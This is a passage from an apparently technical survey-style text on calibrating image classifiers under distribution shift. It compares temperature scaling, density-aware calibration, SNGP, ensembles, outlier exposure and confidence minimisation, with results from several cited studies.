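The number of familiar subtypes made a large difference. The network had trained on 117 kinds of dog and was right on 96% of unseen kinds, with an ECE of 0.022. It had trained on three kinds of big cat and was right on 5% of unseen ones, with an ECE of 0.81. The worst-case advice, to give each of the 25 labels 4%, would have been about right for big cats but far too cautious for dogs. To check that variety was responsible, Su and colleagues kept the number of images per category fixed and raised the number of subtypes from one to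 four. The gap in ECE between unseen and familiar subtypes fell from 0.31 to 0.23.

Pretraining helps but doesn't remove the problem. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, the same gap on the largest dataset fell from 0.192 to 0.128. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested larger pretrained models, including DINOv2 and CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. Two of their eight tasks used unseen subtypes, and others used images from different hospitals, scanners or places. After fine-tuning, these models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever calibration method was used.

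The best results in that study came from ensembles of three fine-tuned models, each with its own temperature, much as Li and Hoiem had recommended. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that adding photographs of textures to the calibration set, about a tenth as many as the familiar images, could partly substitute for unfamiliar validation data. This improved single networks' calibration under shift, even for medical images, but it often worsened calibration on familiar images and often harmed ensembles. A newer method that adjusts the temperature by distance in feature space had mixed results.

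Some newer models are instead underconfident on familiar images. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this on ImageNet in three recent image networks with extensive pretraining. One of them, ConvNeXt, was 86.2% accurate and had an ECE of 0.094. On shifted images, the models' confidence rose relative to their accuracy, which reduced the underconfidence and often lowered their ECE. The shifted images were corrupted or newly collected images of the same classes, not unseen subtypes.

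Fitting a temperature on familiar images can then worsen calibration on unfamiliar ones. An underconfident network needs a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence on all inputs, including those where it was already high enough. For EVA, another of the three models, temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.034 on the most heavily corrupted images. Li and Hoiem had found that a temperature below 1 always made their distilled networks more overconfident, so they calibrated these networks only when the fitted temperature was at least 1. The newer models also don't keep their advantage in every field. When Hekler and colleagues adapted pretrained networks to photographs of skin lesions, calibration error rose with label error in the usual way.

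The most encouraging result is an older one, from models trained on captioned images. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) examined 35 of these models in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*. In tests that included sketches and artistic renditions, temperature scaling lowered their average ECE to 0.05, while the average for networks trained on ImageNet rose to 0.15. A temperature fitted on CIFAR-10 even worked on renditions of ImageNet objects, which have a different set of labels. Su and colleagues found no such transfer for their networks, which had learned only from the training categories.

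Pretraining on specialised images hasn't solved the problem either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 fixed image encoders, most of them pretrained, by training a small classifier on each one's features for satellite images. Under simulated cloud and other disturbances, models pretrained on satellite or aerial images became more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles corrected this. A third method roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

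As in novelty detection, an input that is new to a small classifier may not be new to a model trained on a large part of the web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that a version of CLIP trained only on natural photographs did significantly worse on renditions, such as drawings. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, trained CLIP to forget the styles in a collection of sketches, paintings and clip art. Its average accuracy on 33 other datasets fell from 51.1% to 45.5%, although it also fell by 1.4 points when they continued the training without the forgetting step. Good calibration on a held-out breed may therefore mean either that a pretrained model handles novelty well or that the breed wasn't new to it.

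## Lowering confidence according to distance from the training data

Li and Hoiem's novelty-weighted scaling usually ended up identical to ordinary temperature scaling, because the familiar images used for validation provided no evidence that novel images needed different scaling. Later methods also adjust confidence according to novelty, but measure it by distance in the network's features. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues introduced one of them, density-aware calibration, in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (2023).

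### A temperature computed from distances

The developers run the training images through the finished network and store the features from several layers, usually the output of each main block. They scale every feature vector to length 1. For a new photograph, the system computes the features in the same layers and finds, in each layer l, the distance s_l to the k-th nearest stored vector. This is the nearest-neighbour novelty score, computed at several depths of the network instead of one. A large distance means that the training data contain few similar images. A weighted sum of the distances gives the temperature:

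S(x) = w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + w_L s_L.

The system divides every logit by S(x) before the softmax, so the label never changes. The weights w₁ to w_L can't be negative, because a negative weight would raise confidence on outliers. If they are all zero, only the bias w₀ remains and the method is ordinary temperature scaling.

Suppose the system uses one layer, with a bias of 1 and a weight of 2, and the logit for "dog" is 3 higher than the logit for "cat". At a distance of 0.2, the temperature is 1.4 and the classifier is 90% confident in "dog". At a distance of 0.8, the temperature is 2.6 and it is 76% confident in "dog".

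Tomani and colleagues fit the weights on labelled validation images from the same distribution as the training data. They choose the weights that minimise the squared difference between the network's probabilities and the correct answer, coded as 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. They then pass the rescaled logits to a standard calibrator, such as temperature scaling. If the network is right on 90% of the validation images at a distance of 0.2 and 76% of those at 0.8, the fit gives the weights in the example. If it is equally accurate at both distances, the weight on distance is zero, so distance has no effect.

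The hidden layers were more useful than the logits. Most of the fitted weight fell on a few layers, and the logit layer was never among them. Using every layer didn't reliably improve the results, probably because the extra weights overfitted the validation images. The method added little computing time. Fitting took about 14 minutes for a 169-layer ImageNet network, and each prediction took 37 milliseconds instead of 34.

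Density-aware calibration doesn't prevent the runaway confidence that Hein and colleagues described. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the temperature in the example can't exceed 5. As an input is scaled up without limit, its logits keep growing, and confidence still approaches 100%.

### Results on corrupted images

Tomani and colleagues tested the method on images with 18 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. The table shows ECE averaged over clean images and all corruption levels.

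| Dataset and network | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Temperature scaling with distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 19.27% | 4.96% | 4.49% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 34.41% | 11.54% | 6.49% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 23.83% | 8.80% | 8.77% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet169 | 13.28% | 6.59% | 4.81% |
| ImageNet, Xception | 30.49% | 8.81% | 8.79% |
| ImageNet, BiT-M | 11.71% | 7.17% | 4.40% |
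| ImageNet, ViT-B | 3.78% | 4.23% | 3.80% |

Adding distances to temperature scaling helped all twelve networks tested, although for two of them the gain was 0.03 points or less. In most cases, ordinary temperature scaling had already removed most of the error. ViT-B, a transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, was already well calibrated. Temperature scaling made its calibration worse, and adding distances only restored it to its original level. But combining the distances with a more flexible version of temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 3.34%.

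The method can also worsen calibration. With a calibrator that uses a small neural network to transform the logits, adding distances raised the ECE of DenseNet121 on CIFAR-100 from 11.02% to 15.01%.

Adding distances helped most under heavy corruption. For example, Tomani and colleagues added them to a calibrator that already chose a temperature for each image from its highest probabilities. With VGG16 on CIFAR-100, this raised ECE by 0.45 points on clean images and lowered it by 3.83 points on the most severely corrupted images. With DenseNet169 on ImageNet, it lowered ECE by 0.14 points on clean images and by 1.79 points on the most severely corrupted ones.

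Adding distances improved NLL much less than ECE. For DenseNet169, temperature scaling lowered the average NLL from 2.737 to 2.598, and adding distances lowered it only to 2.568. For a network pretrained on photographs from Instagram, NLL rose slightly, from 1.938 to 1.941. Adding distances therefore brought average confidence closer to accuracy without giving the correct labels much more probability.

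More validation data improved results on clean images but worsened them on heavily corrupted ones. Tomani and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to familiar data.

### Results on natural shifts

Distance-based methods are well suited to corrupted images, because stronger noise or blur usually moves an image's features further from the training data and also makes the label less reliable. Other shifts don't necessarily have both effects. Roschewitz and colleagues added density-aware calibration to several calibrators and tested them on natural shifts. It substantially improved calibration on mammograms from unfamiliar scanners, but made two of the calibrators worse on tissue slides from hospitals that stained their samples differently. It had little effect on chest X-rays from another source or on the two datasets with unseen subtypes.

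The subtype result is the most relevant to the dog of an unseen breed. It agrees with Su and colleagues' finding that Mahalanobis distance couldn't distinguish unseen subtypes from familiar ones. If photographs of a new breed are no further from the training data than photographs of familiar breeds, a distance-based temperature won't lower confidence any more for the new breed.

Roschewitz and colleagues also tested energy-based calibration, which sets each image's temperature by comparing its energy score with the typical scores of images the classifier got right and wrong. Its developers fit it on familiar images plus photographs of textures unrelated to the task. It did well under shift, but so did plain temperature scaling when Roschewitz and colleagues fit it with the same texture photographs, labeled with uniform probabilities. Once all the calibrators had these extra images, the differences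 between them were not statistically significant. The extra images evidently mattered more than having a separate temperature for each input.

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, extended density-aware calibration to 3D object detection, in which a car's software locates the objects around it from camera images or laser scans. Their network represents each candidate object as a list of 256 numbers. For each class, they fitted a density model to the candidates that matched real objects in the training data. The temperature for a new candidate is

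T(z) = T · (1 + γ tanh(s·z)),

where z measures how far the candidate's log density is from the average on the calibration data, in standard deviations. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the temperature stays between (1 − γ)T and (1 + γ)T, however unusual the candidate is. With T = 1.5 and γ = 0.4, for instance, it can vary from 0.9 to 2.1. Beemelmanns and colleagues wanted this limit so that outliers would not cause excessive corrections. They fitted T and s by minimising NLL on familiar driving scenes.

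They measured calibration with a version of ECE that compares confidence with the share of detections that match a real object. The table shows this error for temperature scaling and for isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence using a fitted step function that never decreases. Each class has its own calibrator. The last row gives results for a network trained and calibrated on data from Boston and tested on data from Singapore.

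| Test | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | With density | Isotonic regression | With density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras, corrupted data | 13.0% | 10.3% | 9.7% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Laser scans, corrupted data | 22.5% | 13.4% | 13.0% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Cameras, Boston to Singapore | 10.1% | 8.5% | 8.0% | 5.1% | 3.6% |

Density helped in every row, but by less than the choice of calibrator. Its largest gain was with isotonic regression in Singapore, where it removed more than a quarter of the remaining error. With temperature scaling, density raised the camera network's error on familiar scenes from 5.3% to 5.8%. The network also estimates its uncertainty about each object's size. With one calibrator for all classes, density raised the error of these estimates on corrupted camera images from 6.1% to 6.9%.

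The results from Beemelmanns and colleagues may not apply to a classifier that uses distance to all its training images. They fitted their density model only to correct detections, so a low density can mean that a candidate looks like a typical false detection, even in a familiar scene.

### Learning the response from other data

Developers can fit temperatures to data that differ from the training set, instead of inferring the response to novelty from familiar images. In *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) used pictures of household and office objects in four styles: clip art, art, product pictures and real photographs. They trained a classifier on one style, calibrated it on two others and tested it on the fourth. In one version, they fitted a single temperature to all the calibration pictures. In another, they divided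 these pictures into eight clusters by their features, fitted a temperature to each cluster, and gave each test picture the temperature of the nearest cluster.

Averaged over all the combinations of styles, ECE was 8.7% without calibration and 10.5% with ordinary calibration, which fits a temperature on the training style alone. The single temperature from the two other styles lowered ECE to 6.8%, and using the clusters lowered it to 7.0%. A temperature fitted on labelled pictures from the test style gave 3.9%. On a larger dataset with six styles, ECE was 6.4% with the clusters and 7.8% with the single temperature.

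Calibrating on other styles can also increase calibration error. When Gong and colleagues trained on product pictures and tested on real photographs, the uncalibrated classifier had an ECE of only 4.6%. A single temperature fitted on art and clip art raised it to 10.8%, probably because the classifier was much less accurate on these styles than on real photographs.

*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) fits a temperature for each available source of data, such as each hospital, then uses linear regression to predict an image's temperature from its features. The regression can lower the temperature for some unfamiliar images and raise it for others, whereas density-aware calibration can only raise it as images get farther from the training data.

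On microscope images of cells, with each experimental batch treated as a separate source, one of Yu and colleagues' networks had an expected calibration error of 20.7% on new batches. A single temperature fitted on four other batches reduced this to 11.8%, and the regression reduced it to 5.1%. The gain was smaller on corrupted ImageNet pictures, from 5.7% to 4.6% for a 50-layer ResNet. That test was also fairly easy, because they calibrated on clean images and on the mildest and most severe corruption, then tested on the levels in between. Both experiments needed labelled data from several sources, and Yu and colleagues' analysis also requires the new source to resemble a mixture of the old ones.

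Developers who have only one data source can distort its validation images before fitting a temperature, as Tomani and other co-authors did in 2021. This requires a good guess about how future inputs will differ. Su and colleagues found that corruption lowers confidence more than unseen subtypes do, so a temperature fitted on corrupted images would probably be too low for unseen subtypes.

A single temperature is also a compromise between clean and distorted images. Suppose every logit gap is 3 and the classifier is right on 90% of clean images and 70% of distorted ones. With equal numbers of each, the best temperature is about 2.2, which gives 80% confidence on every image. The classifier is then 10 points underconfident on clean images and 10 points overconfident on distorted ones.

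If unlabelled inputs from the new setting are available, developers can instead give more weight to the validation images that resemble them. Under covariate shift, the average loss in use equals the average of w(x) × loss over the familiar data, where w(x) is the input's density in use divided by its density in training. In *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) estimate w by training a second classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart, then choose the temperature with the lowest weighted ECE. If the sets are equally large and the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the new one, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

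This approach needs no labels from the new setting, but the correct label for each input must be the same in both settings, and the validation images must overlap with the new ones. New images unlike any in the validation set can't influence the result, because there are no similar validation images to weight. Poor overlap also makes the estimate unstable. If 990 of 1,000 validation images have a weight of 0.1 and the other 10 have a weight of 90, those 10 images account for about 90% of the total weight.

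Gong and colleagues measured how much of the avoidable error each method removed. Avoidable error is the difference in error between calibrating on the training style alone and calibrating on labelled pictures from the test style. The best of their own methods removed 60% of it, Wang and colleagues' method removed 25%, and another method based on density ratios removed none. The comparison is rough because the figures for the two rival methods came from earlier papers that used different classifiers.

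### When distance misleads

Distance is a good guide to confidence only if accuracy falls with distance in the new setting about as fast as it did on the validation images. In the first example, adjusting for distance lowered the classifier's confidence from 90% to 76%. This lowers the average NLL if the classifier is right on fewer than about 84% of the distant photographs. If it is right on 95% of them, NLL rises from 0.22 to 0.33. Accuracy could stay that high if a new camera gave every photograph an unusual colour cast but the animals were still easy to recognise.

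Inputs that are close to the training data but that the classifier mislabels are more dangerous, because it remains confident. For example, in Li and colleagues' network, which was trained without dogs, a distance-based temperature would be about as low for dogs as for cats, because their features overlap. The same can happen when the correct label is available, as with an unseen kind of big cat whose features resemble those of another category.

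A shift can also reduce accuracy equally for all inputs, so they all need the same correction. In *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, Bahi (2026) analyses this case for networks that classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another, partly by averaging the features of each item's neighbours. These networks become less accurate when fewer links join items of the same class.

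In Bahi's simplified two-class model, a network calibrated on the old data is right on the shifted data with probability 1/(1 + exp(−κt)), where t is the logit gap and κ depends on the shift. If κ is 0.5 and the gap is 3, the network is 95% confident but right only 82% of the time. A temperature of 1/κ, here 2, corrects this at every level of confidence. If κ is the same for all items, using a separate temperature for each item can't improve on this.

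To find κ, developers need to know the network's accuracy on the new data, which is hard to estimate without labels. Bahi's method for estimating it from unlabelled data removed about half of the calibration error on artificial shifts but was unreliable on five real datasets. A single temperature chosen using the true labels restored calibration on all five.

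## Training networks to be less confident away from the data

Density-aware calibration works on a finished network, so it can't help when that network gives new inputs the same features as familiar ones. Developers can instead build a network whose features reflect how far an input is from the training data, train several networks and average their predictions, or penalise confidence during training on images that don't belong to the task.

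### Features that preserve distance

A network that only has to separate cats from dogs can discard everything else about a photograph, so two very different photographs may end up with nearly the same features. This problem is known as feature collapse. A second problem is that the last layer of an ordinary network computes confidence from how far the features lie from the boundary between labels, whether or not any training example lies nearby.

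The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) changes both parts of a single network. Liu and colleagues designed it to approximate their worst-case formula, which depends on an estimate of how familiar each input is.

Spectral normalisation limits feature collapse. Many networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction g(x) to its input x. Spectral normalisation can ensure that the corrections to two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between the inputs, where α is less than 1. The outputs are then between 1 − α and 1 + α times as far apart as the inputs, so different inputs can't produce the same output. After ten such blocks, two inputs that started a distance of 1 apart are between (1 − α)¹⁰ and (1 + α)¹⁰ apart. With α = 0.1, that is between 0.35 and 2.6. With α = 0.5, it is between 0.001 and 58, so the distance is barely constrained.

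To keep α small, SNGP limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. At every training step, SNGP estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a limit c, scales the matrix down to bring the norm to c. Developers choose c using validation data. If c is too low, each block does little more than copy its input, and accuracy falls. The guarantee is only approximate in practice because real networks lose information when they turn a large image into a much shorter list of features.

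SNGP's other change replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, which predicts each logit for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. The similarity between two feature vectors h and h′ is

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2),

which is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for distant ones. The Gaussian process also gives each prediction a variance. In the simplest case, with one training example whose value is known exactly, the variance at distance d is 1 − exp(−d²). It is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at a distance of 1, and 0.98 at a distance of 2. An exact calculation with many examples would need a matrix with one row for each of them. SNGP approximates it with 1,024 random cosine functions of the features and computes the variance terms in the last pass over the training data.

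The network then divides every logit by

√(1 + (π/8) × variance)

before the softmax, so the variance acts as a temperature. Suppose the logit for "dog" is 3 above the logit for "cat". With a variance of 1, the temperature is 1.18 and the classifier is 93% confident. With a variance of 20, the temperature is 2.98 and confidence is 73%. The logits themselves also shrink towards zero, because no training example is similar enough to favour any label. If the gap has shrunk to 1 where the variance is 20, confidence is 58%. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, by Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021), notes that the output becomes uniform far from the data because the Gaussian process starts from logits of zero.

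The scale of the variance matters a great deal, because capping the variance at 1 would cap the temperature at 1.18. Liu and colleagues choose the scale by minimising NLL on a small held-out set of familiar data. SNGP shares a weakness with Li and Hoiem's novelty-weighted scaling, since that set contains no evidence of how fast accuracy falls on unfamiliar inputs.

### How well SNGP works

Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with versions that have only one of its two changes. They also compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages ten runs of one network with random units switched off, and with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. The table's first three columns show ECE on corrupted images, and the last shows the AUROC for detecting requests that a virtual assistant can't handle. For that task, they trained BERT to sort requests into 150 categories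 and added 1,500 test requests that fit none of them.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Requests (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.153 | 0.258 | 0.103 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.150 | 0.268 | 0.074 | 0.922 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.100 | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.941 |
| SNGP | 0.099 | 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.969 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.099 | 0.136 | 0.046 | 0.938 |
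| Ensemble | 0.092 | 0.146 | 0.047 | 0.964 |
| Ensemble of SNGP networks | 0.042 | 0.064 | 0.050 | 0.973 |

On corrupted images, SNGP cut the ordinary network's ECE by 35% to 77% but raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, so the improvement came from its confidence rather than from better labels. NLL fell from 2.66 to 1.92 on corrupted CIFAR-100, but only from 3.21 to 3.03 on corrupted ImageNet.

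On images, almost all of the improvement came from the Gaussian process. Adding spectral normalisation to it changed ECE by 0.001 on the two CIFAR sets, so these results give little support to the idea that feature collapse was the main problem. The idea has more support on the text task, where spectral normalisation raised the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.969 and lowered ECE from 0.075 to 0.014.

Preserving distance is useful only if the distance is meaningful. Fortuin and colleagues point out that the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images may have little to do with what they show. The network has some freedom to learn features in which distances are more meaningful, and doing so improves its accuracy, but spectral normalisation alone doesn't ensure that it will.

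A method can detect unfamiliar inputs well and still have poorly calibrated confidence. IsoMax+, one of the rival methods, trains a network to place each input's features close to a prototype of the correct class. Of the single networks trained on CIFAR-10, it was the best at detecting CIFAR-100 images, with an AUROC of 0.918 against 0.902 for SNGP. But it was extremely underconfident on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with an ECE of 0.525 even though 95.6% of its labels were correct.

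### Averaging networks that disagree

An ensemble averages its members' probabilities, so its confidence is never higher than their average confidence, and it is lower only when they disagree about the most probable label. Members disagree more often on unfamiliar inputs, because training makes them agree on familiar ones but constrains them much less elsewhere.

Bayesian networks use the same idea more formally. Instead of one set of weights, a Bayesian network has a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior, and averages its predictions over this distribution. The entropy of the averaged prediction then splits into two parts:

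total uncertainty = average entropy of the separate predictions + disagreement between them.

The average entropy is called aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement is called epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one set of weights gives "dog" 90% and another gives "cat" 90%. The average prediction is 50% for each label, with a total uncertainty of 0.693, of which 0.325 is aleatoric and 0.368 epistemic. If both sets of weights give 50% to each label, the average prediction is the same but the epistemic part is zero. A photograph of an unseen breed might produce the first case, and a blurred photograph might produce the second.

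An ensemble doesn't correct an error that all its members share. If every member gives "dog" 90% for a pizza, the ensemble does too. The members learned from the same photographs, so they may all rely on the same misleading cue. Hein and colleagues' result also applies to ensembles. As an input is scaled up without limit, each member's confidence approaches 100%, and so does the ensemble's unless the members disagree about the label.

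Liu and colleagues show such a shared error in a test with two features and two crescent-shaped classes. An ensemble of ten ordinary networks was uncertain only near the boundary between the classes, and was confident about a group of distant points that were not in its training data. SNGP was uncertain about those points. An ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.946 for a single network.

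Ensembles have a better record on unfamiliar inputs with a valid label. In an influential 2019 study, Ovadia and co-authors compared methods on clean and increasingly corrupted data. Temperature scaling fitted on familiar data fell short under shift, and some methods that average over models did much better. Liu and colleagues ran the same kind of test. On corrupted images, their ensembles were better calibrated than single networks and more accurate, by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 points on ImageNet. SNGP didn't improve accuracy nearly as much.

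The two methods can also be combined, since one changes each network and the other averages them. On corrupted CIFAR-10, an ensemble of SNGP networks had less than half the ECE of either an ordinary ensemble or a single SNGP network. On clean ImageNet, however, the combination raised ECE from 0.013 to 0.039. An ensemble's confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members, so averaging members that were already well calibrated probably made the ensemble underconfident.

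The main drawback of averaging is the computation it requires. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, review many substitutes that need less, such as networks that share most of their layers and differ only in the last one. They still treat full ensembles as the gold standard, because only complete networks trained separately reach really different solutions. Exact Bayesian averaging is feasible only for the simplest networks, and one common approximation doubles the number of values to learn.

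### More familiar data can make detection worse

Epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty about a network's weights that remains after seeing the training data. It shrinks as the data grow and vanishes with unlimited data, but inputs from new classes can still appear. Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty therefore can't be the right measure for detecting new classes, even if a method could compute it perfectly.

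To illustrate this, they took the features of an 18-layer ImageNet network and trained a Bayesian last layer to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart. They approximated the posterior over its weights with a normal distribution. As they added training images, the posterior contracted and the layer became worse at detecting inputs from other classes, with results approaching those of an ordinary layer with a single set of weights.

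The argument is strongest for models with a fixed number of weights. In an exact Gaussian process with SNGP's similarity function, an input far from every training example keeps its high variance no matter how many familiar examples there are, because none of them resembles it. SNGP only partly avoids the problem, because its 1,024 cosine functions turn the Gaussian process into a model with a fixed number of weights. Neither version helps when an input's features coincide with those of a familiar class, and more data only make the classifier more confident in the wrong label.

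The shrinking is less of a problem for out-of-distribution prediction. If a classifier has seen so many dogs that every plausible set of weights correctly labels an unseen breed "dog", high confidence is appropriate.

### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure trains the network to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images. Its loss has two terms:

average over familiar examples of −log p_y(x) + α × average over outliers of −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′).

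Here p_y(x) is the probability of the correct label for a familiar image x, x′ is an image from the outlier collection, K is the number of labels, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term is the usual NLL. The second is lowest when all K labels get the same probability. With ten labels, an outlier's loss is 2.30 if the probabilities are uniform and 4.06 if one label gets 90% and the others split the remaining 10% equally.

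*Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), used a very similar loss a little earlier and recognized that the choice of outliers was crucial. In a test with two features, training with 100 outliers scattered over a large area left the classifier overconfident close to the familiar data. When the 100 outliers came from a smaller area around the familiar data, the classifier was confident only near that data and not in the rest of the larger area. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a second network to generate outliers near the edge of the familiar data.

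Their experiments with real images show that the benefit depends on the choice of outliers. Training a house-number classifier with CIFAR-10 pictures as outliers let it detect three other kinds of unfamiliar image almost perfectly. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with house numbers as outliers detected other house numbers with an AUROC of 0.999, but its AUROC for small ImageNet pictures fell from 0.40 to 0.32, further below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the house numbers evidently taught it little about photographs of objects.

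Lee and colleagues also worried that the extra term might make the classifier less accurate. But its accuracy on familiar CIFAR-10 images was 80.1% without the term and 80.6% with it. In a 2025 experiment, Li and colleagues tested accuracy on shifted images too. They trained two 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and the other with outlier exposure, using small photographs from a dataset called TIN-597 as outliers and α = 0.5. They averaged the results over three training runs of each.

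The network with outlier exposure was better at detecting new-class images in most of the six sets. The exception was handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs in the outlier collection. But the network was less accurate on familiar images, and its accuracy fell by more than 10% on covariate-shifted ones, which were CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption and two collections of other photographs of the same kinds of object. The shifted images still belong to classes the network can output, so the training made it worse at classifying images that it could have labeled correctly.

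A likely reason is that a blurred or unusual photograph of a dog resembles the outlier photographs more than a clear one does. The loss shrinks the gaps between logits for such images, so a slight distortion can change which label comes first. The wrong labels then come with low confidence, which also explains how outlier exposure could be the best calibrated of the four methods that Rashid and colleagues tested on corrupted images, since good calibration doesn't require high accuracy.

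Li and colleagues tested one network design, one outlier collection and one value of α, so the loss in accuracy may differ with other choices. The loss isn't inevitable, at least on familiar images. According to figures in Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, networks released with the original outlier exposure paper were as accurate as ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 points more accurate on CIFAR-100.

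### Lowering confidence on a mixed set

Outlier exposure requires a collection with no familiar classes, but Choi and colleagues argue that developers don't need to filter those classes out. Their method, data-driven confidence minimisation, trains a network normally and then continues training with the same kind of two-term loss. The second term uses unlabelled images from the setting where the classifier will work, which include both familiar and new classes.

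The argument is that a familiar image is subject to two opposing pressures. The confidence term pushes its probabilities towards uniform, while the usual loss on labelled examples pushes the probability of the correct label up. A new-class image is subject only to the confidence term. If p is the true probability of a label and λ the weight of the confidence term, the loss for a familiar image is lowest when the network outputs

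(p + λ/K)/(1 + λ).

With ten labels, λ = 0.5 and an image whose label is certain, the best output for the correct label is (1 + 0.05)/1.5, or 70%. For a new-class image, the best output is 10% for every label. Any threshold between 10% and 70% on the highest output then separates known-class images from new-class ones.

In Choi and colleagues' formula, the confidence term still lowers confidence on familiar images, although they describe its effect there as "cancelled out". A label that is always right ends up with 70% confidence, which is fine for detection but poor calibration. They accept that their method gives a lower bound on the true confidence and consider this good enough for a system that can abstain. Their CIFAR-100 plots show low confidence mainly on unfamiliar images, so real networks' confidence on familiar images may not fall to 70%.

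The proof rests on several conditions:

- The familiar images in the unlabelled set are also in the training set.
- Familiar and new-class images don't overlap, and each familiar image has only one correct label.
- Training comes close to the lowest possible loss, and the network's output changes smoothly with its input.
- Later inputs lie close to images that were in the unlabelled set or the training set.

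The first condition matters most for a dog of an unseen breed. Such a dog can be in the unlabelled set but not in the training set, so only the confidence term applies to it directly. Training then pushes a cat-or-dog classifier towards 50% on a photograph it may have been labelling correctly. The claim that filtering is unnecessary covers familiar images but not unfamiliar inputs that have a valid label.

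The detection results are strong. The table shows averages over four sets of new-class images for the same network design. A false positive here is a familiar image that the detector flags as new when its threshold is set to catch 95% of new-class images.

| Method | CIFAR-10: false positives | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-100: false positives | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 30.9% | 94.7% | 72.1% | 73.9% |
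| Outlier exposure | 6.6% | 94.7% | 59.4% | 75.7% |
| Confidence minimisation | 1.0% | 93.6% | 2.6% | 71.2% |

Confidence minimisation has a large advantage in this comparison because its unlabelled images come from the same sources as the test images, while outlier exposure uses a general collection. It also lowered accuracy on familiar images by 1.1 points for CIFAR-10 and 2.7 points for CIFAR-100. When half of CIFAR-100's classes were familiar and the other half new, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 71.8%, and the AUROC was 0.743, slightly below the 0.754 from an ordinary network's confidence. In practice, the method therefore does some harm on known examples, at least where the new classes resemble the familiar ones.

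In another test that supports this, Choi and colleagues used the test images as the unlabelled set, so only the confidence term acted on the familiar test images. With small ImageNet pictures as the new classes, the false positive rate of an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-100 rose from 7.8% to 16.3%. They attribute the general drop in performance to lower confidence on familiar images.

Choi and colleagues propose a different version for inputs that have a valid label. They lower confidence only on validation images that the network labels wrongly, and add the ones it labels correctly to the training set. The method needs no images from the future setting. It raised accuracy from 56.4% to 59.4% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and from 63.1% to 78.7% on tissue slides from unfamiliar hospitals. Part of the gain came from training on more labelled images, since ordinary further training on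 the validation set reached 57.6% and 72.8%. Penalising confidence where the network makes mistakes evidently does less damage than penalising it on everything outside the training data.

### Choosing between the approaches

The costs and accuracy figures in this table come from the experiments above. The last row refers to the version of confidence minimisation that uses unlabelled images.

| Approach | Cost | Assumption about future inputs | Effect on accuracy |
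|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | One network and one pass per input | Errors increase with distance in the features | Up by 0.3 to 0.6 points on corrupted images |
| Ensemble of ten | Ten training runs and ten passes per input | The networks disagree where they are wrong | Up by 1.4 to 4.4 points on corrupted images |
| Outlier exposure | One network and a large collection of outliers | New classes resemble the collection | Down by more than 10% on shifted images |
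| Confidence minimisation | Further training for each new setting | Later inputs resemble the unlabelled sample | Down by 0.7 to 6.5 points on familiar images |

The best method depends on which unfamiliar inputs are likely. If most are pizzas, the two methods that train on outliers are attractive, because detecting the pizzas matters more than losing some accuracy on unusual dogs. If most are unseen breeds, an ensemble is safer, since it lowers confidence without training the network to treat an odd-looking dog as having no label. SNGP is a good substitute for the ensemble where ten passes per input would take too long, as on a phone or in a car, provided that unfamiliar breeds lie further from the training data.

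## Deciding whether to answer, and acting when refusal is not possible

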